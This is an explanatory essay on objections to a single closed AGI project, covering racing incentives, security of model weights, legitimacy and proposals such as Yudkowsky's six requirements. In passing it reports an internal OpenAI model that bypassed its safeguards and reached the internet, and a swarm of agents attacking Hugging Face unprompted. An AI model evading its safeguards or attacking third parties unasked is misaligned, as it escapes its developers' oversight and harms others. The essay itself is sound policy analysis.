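# Objections to a single centralized AGI project: concentrated power, legitimacy and group error

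## What a single closed AGI project would be, and who has proposed one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers set the bar higher. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), reserves the term for systems that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Under either definition, AGI could do AI research, so whoever has it first might pull further ahead.

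Several companies are competing to build AGI. Some people who expect it to be dangerous would prefer that a single trusted project, closed to outsiders, build it first or be the only one allowed to try.

Their worry starts with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them what goals the system will pursue. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, the result could be a misaligned takeover, in which people lose control to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. The weights also matter because anyone who copies them has the model, and can run it or strip out its safeguards without paying for the training.

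A project is single when one organisation alone develops the most advanced AI within a country, an alliance or the world. It is closed when it keeps its code, methods and results from outsiders and limits which of its own staff can see them. A project can have one property without the other. If six rival companies each guard their weights, all six projects are closed but none is single, while a world monopoly could still publish everything. Most people who want a single project also want it closed, because publication would give everyone else the means to catch up.

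### Yudkowsky's six requirements

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives an unusually concrete account of what such a project would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on alignment, had written it in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him to list the qualities of a good project. He complained at the time that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join.

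In the discussion beneath the text, Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, quoted the institute's 2017 reasoning for seeking one good project. MIRI argued that humanity needs a long stable period in which to decide what future it wants, and must first end the period in which any careless developer of AGI could destroy everything. Doing so probably requires some new technology, and the quickest way to get it is to build a limited, aligned AGI that carries out a small set of engineering tasks. Building that AGI safely takes time, which only a project with a large lead over its rivals would have. MIRI therefore wanted a project with such a lead, and the six requirements describe an organisation that could gain one and be fit to use it.

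| Requirement | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in control, up to the final board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | All staff accept secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff aim at something like what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and put not destroying humanity first |
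| Alignment mindset | A technical lead able to invent deep safety measures has practically unlimited authority to carry them out |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else |

Below "adequate" stand two lower levels, "token" and "improving", and for some requirements Yudkowsky adds a higher one.

Yudkowsky uses "command" to mean both who legally owns the code and the running AGI and who could in practice have them copied, altered or released. The token level requires only that this power not lie with people who reject the idea of aligning AGI or who want an AGI in every household. His two examples of such people are Larry Page, co-founder of Google, whom he describes as expecting AGI to be friendly on its own, and Elon Musk, who as of 2015 apparently wanted to release superhuman AI as open source. A project improves when a legal contract transfers control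 of the AI from the board to the researchers who understand alignment. At the adequate level, the whole chain of command understands the danger, and the board would not object if the technical leaders kept a means of erasing the disks ready in case the board suddenly tried to publish the AI. At the excellent level, no local authority could intervene and undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew of no way to move toward this level without making things worse.

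This standard would make a strange constitution. The test is what the commanders believe. Control shifts towards the technical staff, who at the adequate level could destroy the project's product against their own board's wishes, and no level requires that anyone outside be able to remove them. Motives fall under a separate category, the common good, where even the token level excludes people who openly praise dictatorship provided they are the dictator. The standard also depends on particular people. Yudkowsky wrote that a project could acquire the right alignment mindset essentially only by trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares to do the work, with some allowance for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

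Closure concerns what staff would willingly give away, while theft falls under operational security. A project reaches the token level if a researcher can decline to publish an idea that would speed up AGI with only moderate harm to their career. It reaches the improving level when the people who see the need for secrecy form a closed unit inside the organisation with the leaders' approval. It reaches the adequate level when everyone agrees on that need and the project shares knowledge only with those who need it. Merging projects does not improve closure, because the weaker partner sets the level. If a project with adequate closure joins one at the improving level, it becomes a closed unit inside an open organisation, which is still the improving level.

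Yudkowsky wanted such strictness because he expected the project to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet align well enough for the one limited act that would stop others from destroying the world. During that year, anybody with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad as leaked code, since he guessed that a rival who had them could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour. Someone who expects alignment to be easier, or who thinks that many parties with AGI could hold one another in check, has much less reason to want closure. Even if Yudkowsky's forecast is right, researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor, or start one, as a commenter named Ofer pointed out under the text.

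### How Yudkowsky grades a single project

The idea of a single project appears in the text under resources, where the scale continues past "adequate" to "excellent" and then "unrealistic". These top two grades apply only to resources, but both assume a project that is at least adequate in everything else.

"Excellent" describes a single major project that much of the research community regards as "The Good Project". Good people join it and think competing with it would be unwise. Rivals are not outlawed and may exist, but they lack either the money or the talent and insight. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely difficult to create such a project with trustworthy command and the right mindset, and he warned that failed attempts could leave behind even worse competitors.

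Yudkowsky labels as "Unrealistic" a single global Manhattan Project, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It has orders of magnitude more computing power and research labour than anyone else, something prevents other projects from arising, and it can spend ten or more extra years on alignment. Yudkowsky thought a more competent civilisation would do it this way, but he told readers not to try. He thought they could not bring about such a project with adequate command, so they would only create another dangerous competitor. If that competitor did align its AGI, the outcome could be a "hell of an s-risk given the probable command structure". An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The commanders he had in mind were Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and the United Nations Security Council.

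Yudkowsky thus concedes much of the case against centralisation, even though he wrote the standards for a trusted closed project. He held that the strongest version of such a project would probably answer to the wrong people, and that success at alignment would then make matters worse. He raised a similar concern about security. He would rate military-grade protection against theft as excellent, but he found it hard to see how a project could seek it without harming itself, because any body able to deploy such force would be hard to trust with command of the project.

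He did not concede that a small group with the right beliefs would be dangerous for the same reason. He expected the first aligned AGI to give its operators a single veto over dangerous uses of AGI, and treated that as a reason to choose the operators well. He and his colleagues did not think anyone had passed the test. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six counts.

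### Four forms of single project

Who would command the project? Proposals divide mostly on that question, and the dangers differ accordingly.

The simplest version is a single leading company. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought the obvious candidate was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind closed itself off, tightened its security, somehow acquired the right mindset and let a trustworthy group command the closed unit. This arrangement doesn't forbid anyone else to build AGI, so the company is alone only while it stays ahead. By Yudkowsky's own account, one new entrant can end that lead. He blamed Musk's part in founding OpenAI for an arms race that spoiled DeepMind's attempt to get decisively ahead.

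A merged national project would replace the separate AI companies with one effort under a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines a merger of Western developers, which would create one project with pooled computing power, no Western competitor and close ties to the US government. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that analogies to the nuclear project are misdirecting AI policy. The US government does run a large AI programme, the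 Genesis Mission, but its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes it as a science initiative that joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories. On that description, the companies stay separate and keep building their own models.

An allied public-private partnership shares the project between several friendly governments and their companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one led by the United States, which would start with a pilot, grow, and absorb the remaining projects in a late phase. His case rests partly on cost. If recent trends continue, he expects the largest training runs to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which almost no company could afford. He grants that the proposal would be much less compelling if those trends did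 not continue or if better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

The last form is an international project, which the governments of several countries sponsor and oversee under a treaty. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work. MacAskill's version for Forethought borrows from Intelsat, which countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites together, and gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters. His international project therefore differs less from Belfield's allied one than the labels suggest.

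MacAskill expects an international project to restrain each member, to have more legitimacy than a project run by the US government alone, and perhaps to hold a larger lead, but also to have more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets could leak. He expects it to be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and to make fewer concessions to authoritarian states, but to be less legitimate and less likely to include China. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but also concentrate power. He tentatively prefers the international project to all three alternatives, though he says he is not confident.

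### Nationalisation, equity stakes and licensing

Part of this question entered American politics in 2026, mostly under the name of nationalisation. People used the word for several arrangements, few of which would produce a single project.

State ownership of several AI firms is the proposal closest to a single project. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that the public cannot leave it in the hands of oligarchs. His demand concerns who owns the companies, and a government could own all of them and still let them compete, as some states have done with banks. But ownership would also let it order them to merge, so nationalisation could become a single project without a further law. In June, Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute,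 2026) had attacked all proposals of this kind, arguing that every major technological revolution brings the same call for the state to manage or own a powerful technology in the name of safety, security or jobs.

An equity stake gives the state a share of the profits, and sometimes a vote. On 5 June President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, with other laboratories contributing similar shares to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Mike Masnick called this kind of government ownership nationalisation in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*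 (2026). That term is a stretch, because a 5% stake would not let the government tell a company's researchers what to build or stop its rivals.

How much control a government gains from owning shares depends on the rights attached to them. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* distinguishes non-voting shares, which would pass AI profits on to citizens, from "golden shares", which would give a government a veto when public safety is at risk. The United States already holds a golden share in U.S. Steel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported a Cato Institute count of the companies in which the federal government held stakes by late November 2026. The largest commitment had bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Trump said at the time that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, but that he worried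 about the legal side. Tad DeHaven, the Cato analyst, objects that a government with such holdings becomes a referee with money on the teams. That conflict of interest is real, but it arises only while there are still competing companies.

Licensing would let the state block training runs or model releases without changing who owns the companies. Belfield ultimately wants the allied project but wants licensing first. Regulators might have to approve very large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments, and might later decide whether a company may release the finished model. Before the November elections, senators of both parties were reportedly negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with an appeal to the federal courts. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship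 Plan Yet* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, relays this from Reuters. In the same article, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, predicts that a federal department with power over releases would lead to surveillance and censorship.

The government can restrict a developer without owning a share in it. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Still, a licensing authority deals with many applicants and builds nothing itself. It would resemble the sponsor of a single project only if it kept approving one developer and refusing the rest.

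In early December 2026 the American AI industry still consisted of competing companies, and an accord with the administration set terms for supervising them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss the accord, which those companies had signed. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim for a committee of independent directors at each firm to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

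### The objection as an argument

Critics of a single closed project raise several objections, which work best as one argument with separable premises, any of which a defender can reject. Writing for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", which they call a best guess under great uncertainty. Their case rests on the risk of concentrated power and doubts about the project's benefits, and doesn't require the claim that closed groups think badly. Someone who cares mainly about democratic authority could accept every benefit claimed for the project and still object.

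1. A single AGI project would hold unprecedented power. In the extreme case, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes, AI improves so fast that the first project to succeed becomes a de facto world government. The same note allows that progress may hit bottlenecks and competitors may soon catch up, in which case this premise weakens.
2. That power would be unsafe and unauthorised. Those in command, or insiders who got round them, could use it to rule, and the people subject to their decisions would never have given them the right to decide.
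3. A closed group would judge badly. Secrecy and shared conviction would keep out the critics who might catch its mistakes, and reliance on one technical approach would let one mistake affect everything.
4. The claimed benefits, less racing between developers and better protection against theft, do not make up for these dangers. This premise compares the project with the alternatives, so its truth depends on how well several regulated developers would do instead.
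5. Therefore governments and companies should not create such a project, and people who fear AGI should not ask them to.

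## Whether one project would slow the race

The main safety argument for a single project is that it would end the competition between developers. It has three premises.

1. Developers racing to build AGI cut safety work that would slow them down, because each fears that a rival will finish first.
2. The fewer developers there are, the less each one cuts.
3. A single project has nobody to race, so it would cut nothing for the sake of speed.

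If all three hold, merging the developers makes a disaster less likely. The argument applies even to developers who understand the danger, because a careful company may still hurry if it expects a careless one to win otherwise.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the first two premises into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

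A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. In equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team shave a tiny amount *ε* off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. Against that, it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop shaving when the gain equals the loss:

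*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

With *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams still face a 60% chance, but two teams take full precautions and face none. An extra rival makes a team's own recklessness less likely to hurt it, because a team that will probably lose seldom suffers from its own low safety. The amount that a little recklessness improves the team's odds of winning stays the same. A higher *µ* lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

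More information raises the risk of disaster, which surprised the researchers. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, because a team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks. It is 42% if everyone knows every team's capability. In that last case, the second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. This benefits the second team only if the gap is smaller than *s* × *e*, where *s* is the leader's safety level and *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by *e*, up to total safety, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

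AI companies publish benchmark scores and can test one another's released models, so they are probably closer to full information than to ignorance. The result gives some support to closed projects, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

The second premise does not hold when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win a race with many teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

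The paper does not analyse a race with only one team, the case that matters for the third premise. Its model implies that a team with no rivals gains nothing from speed, so it chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. This assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. A real project could take every precaution it knew of and still get alignment wrong. The model therefore supports the claim that a monopolist would skimp less on safety, but it does not show how safe the monopolist's AI would be.

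### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for fewer projects applies even without rivalry. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider several agents who all want only the common good, each able to take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one agent has to underestimate the harm. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, gives the example of five people deciding whether to release a dangerous technology. Four decide against it, and the fifth releases it.

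Suppose five independent projects each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so there is about a 23% chance that at least one releases a dangerous system. A single project with the same judgement would have a 5% chance of doing so.

The comparison assumes that the five projects make errors independently. If they rely on the same tests and share the same blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance of a release will then be nearer 5% than 23%, and a merger will reduce it much less.

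If the projects really do judge independently, a merger loses the benefit of their separate judgments. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position agree to go along with the group. If three of the five projects had to judge the system safe before any could release it, the chance of a wrong release would be about 0.1%, far below the 5% for a single project. Separate projects can therefore avoid the unilateralist's curse by deciding jointly, but only if somebody can hold them to the decision. That condition is hard to meet, which is the best reason to prefer a merger on this point.

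A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually helped, and notes that the philosophers it replies to concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair warning against conformity as a general rule. It has less force against a rule for releasing AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, because the past successes come from a world that survived its mistakes.

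### Whether the race would stop or move

Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, accept that merging the Western developers would probably reduce racing among them, but doubt that it would do so by much. Teams inside one project could still race each other, for example. This rivalry should be milder than that between companies, because colleagues share in each other's success and the same managers can tell both teams to stop.

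What would happen without a merger matters more. Governments could regulate several developers at once. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia announced in November that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating there. One bill in Congress would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hadshar and Davidson think such regulation is quite feasible but list its failure as one of the main ways they could be wrong about centralisation.

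Competition can also reward safety. Rivals have a motive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products, so far as customers can tell the difference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this a race to the top and has built his company's strategy on it. His evidence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), comes mainly from recruitment. When new employees say that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

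That is one executive's account of his own company. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His deeper objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front for its example to influence others, so it draws them into racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practice. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A race to the top also mainly rewards safety that outsiders can see. Customers notice when a model helps somebody write malware, but few could tell whether its developer had tested it properly for hidden goals.

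None of this addresses the race with China, which a merger might make worse. Hadshar and Davidson start from the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead has less need to hurry. Pooling all the West's computing power should speed up American development and widen the lead. Going faster early could then let the United States go slower later, when AI passes human level and caution matters most. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal their models. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically harder, however large the lead.

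Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the American projects would, on balance, intensify the race between the United States and China. They admit that they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete or if the merger goes unusually well. They are predicting how Beijing would react to something that has not happened, and a defender of centralisation can reasonably predict a different reaction.

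### How much time a merger could buy

The value of a merger depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has a stake in this estimate, since he is also campaigning to keep advanced chips from China. Zvi thinks the lead is larger, especially in terms of China's ability to advance the frontier itself rather than catch up with it. Where Chinese developers publish their weights, the lag also limits how long the West could keep a capability to itself.

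If these figures are right, an American company that slows down alone can lose its place within a few months, but a merged American project could slow down for roughly six to twelve months before Chinese developers drew level. That is a real gain, though separate companies under a common speed limit could gain the same time if the limit held.

A lead of six to twelve months may also be too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei estimated that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project was a two-year lead. To have that much time, an American project would need China to slow down too, or would have to pull further ahead first.

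A merged project might well move more slowly than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to have more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. Without outside rivals, the slower pace would be partly an advantage for anyone who wants more time for safety work, although it would also delay the medical and economic benefits of AI. But with China behind by a year or less, moving more slowly would use up the project's lead.

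The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful the closer a project is to dangerous capabilities. Bureaucracy delays everything, including the early work that builds a lead and the safety research itself. A project that moved quickly and then stopped on purpose would make better use of the same months of delay, provided its leaders were willing to stop.

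### Slowing down without a merger

Companies have recently tried to slow down while remaining competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations called this extremely complex arms control and argued that the race could not slow down.

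Within six months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their work without any such agreement. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down has competitive disadvantages.

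These decisions count against a crude version of the first premise, that rivals always sacrifice safety for speed. Anthropic made its announcement only eleven days after listing its shares on the stock market. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is only weak evidence that investors did not mind.

The delays were also small. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company will wait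 when its rivals must wait too, though it may have other causes, since he presents the 14 days as a first experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

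Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Advocates of a merger can fairly say that voluntary restraint lasts only as long as the leaders' competitive position allows it, and that OpenAI acted after something had already gone wrong. Opponents can answer that nobody knows whether a single project would have stopped any sooner.

The programmer Jeremy Howard suggested another way to slow the race (quoted in Willison 2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, said that the frontier would then by definition stay where it was. That doesn't follow, because the second company could use the model to build a better one. His plan would spread power more evenly, but in the racing model a smaller lead means less safety.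 Measures against concentrated power can therefore conflict with measures against racing.

In his September essay, Amodei called for more than separate pauses. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He considered this urgent because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

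The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, promised to admit evaluators. Zvi writes that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because it has trade secrets to protect. This is a drawback of keeping rivals separate. Inside one project, evaluators would see everything without exposing one company's secrets to another, but they would have only that organisation's word that they had seen everything.

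Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 also expects the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. If the companies behind the leaders stay out, the body may slow the leaders only until those companies catch up.

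Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He feared that the leading companies would use coordination to keep newcomers out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf likewise points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Their suspicion applies more strongly to a merger, which would remove the competitors.

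The governments have shown less interest in slowing down than the companies have. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two countries have taken some steps towards cooperation. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

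Supporters of centralisation can reasonably cite this as evidence that agreements between companies will not settle the race with China. But it also weakens the case for a merged American project, because the government that would run it has just refused to slow down.

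## Whether one project would be harder to steal from

A lead over rivals buys time for safety work only while the rivals cannot copy the model. Supporters of a single project therefore add an argument about security:

1. One project has fewer security systems that can fail than several projects have, and perhaps fewer dangerous models to guard.
2. It can spend more on guarding them than any one company could, and the government behind it can lend its own security agencies.
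3. Thieves are therefore less likely to get the weights.

Theft would spread a model's capabilities. If a model can help make a biological weapon, a stolen copy can help the thief make one, and the developer can no longer monitor him or refuse his requests. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson add that this matters more if AI makes technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

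Theft would also shrink the lead. Suppose an American project is ten months ahead of China, and there is a 30% chance that China steals its weights. The lead then averages about seven months, but the project will really have either ten months or very few. It may not know which, so it might slow down for safety when China has already caught up. A thief would still lack the methods and perhaps the computing power to build the next model, though this would matter less if the stolen model were good at AI research.

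### How well developers guard their models

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on how strong an attacker the developer could probably stop. As Belfield summarises them, a developer at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping the most capable states takes SL4 or SL5, and companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach those levels. Yudkowsky assumes that the thief is a major government, so his adequate level of operational security belongs near the top of this scale. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had yet reached SL3.

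Two years later, OpenAI employees described weaknesses there of the kind that SL3 is meant to cover. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said staff had been warning its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, and some employees thought a foreign government could learn about its technology relatively easily. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In August 2026, according to a person familiar with the matter, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

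Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. If he is right, racing weakens both security and safety work, and a merger would help with both. This is a better argument for a single project than the one about money, since the leading companies already have plenty of money. However, it applies only to rivalry between the companies that merge. A national project rushing to beat China could also sacrifice security for speed.

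### Attack surface

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in. Hadshar and Davidson observe that part of it grows with the number of projects, because each project has its own security systems, and part grows with the total number of people and buildings. Merging projects reduces only the first part.

If four companies with 3,000 employees each merge and keep everyone, one security system replaces four, but a foreign agent could still bribe or threaten any of 12,000 people. If the government then expands the project to 20,000 people, the agent has more potential targets than before the merger. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merged project could have a larger attack surface than the separate companies if it grew well beyond their combined size.

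The risk of theft depends more on how many people can reach the weights than on how many a project employs. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If 12,000 people have access, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 11%. With 20,000 it is about 18%. If a single project with 20,000 staff gives only 1,000 of them access, the chance falls to about 1%. Such limits might be easier to impose under government control, but four separate companies could get the same result without merging by admitting 250 people each.

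The number of copies of a model also depends on how many customers it serves, not just on who owns it. A company with millions of customers runs its model in many data centres, each of which needs a copy of the weights. A single project serving the same customers would need roughly as many copies of its own model, though it would not have to guard several companies' models. It could cut the number much further only by serving fewer people, and so keeping for itself more of the power that AI brings.

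### A single target

A merged project would be a more attractive target than any of the companies it replaced. It would hold the best model in the West, along with the methods of several former competitors, and a rival government would have more reason to fear it. Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to face more serious attacks than a company would. The attacks might also begin earlier, leaving the project less time to prepare its defences. They think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more would be at stake for the thief, and they don't know which effect is larger.

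A defender of centralisation can answer that attackers are already trying to steal from AI companies. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms (Fortune, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A merger cannot provoke much more effort if China is already doing nearly all it can to get into the leading American companies, but it could provoke a great deal more if China is holding back its best people and methods for a target that would justify using them. Outsiders have little means of finding out which is true, since the Ding case shows that such thefts already happen but not how much harder China could try.

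A successful theft from the merged project would also do more damage, because the thief would get everything the companies had pooled instead of one company's model and methods. The difference matters less for weights than for research ideas, since the leading companies' models are only months apart.

### Criminals and major powers

Merging projects would do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from a major power, which is a different task. This distinction is missing from the security argument for a single project.

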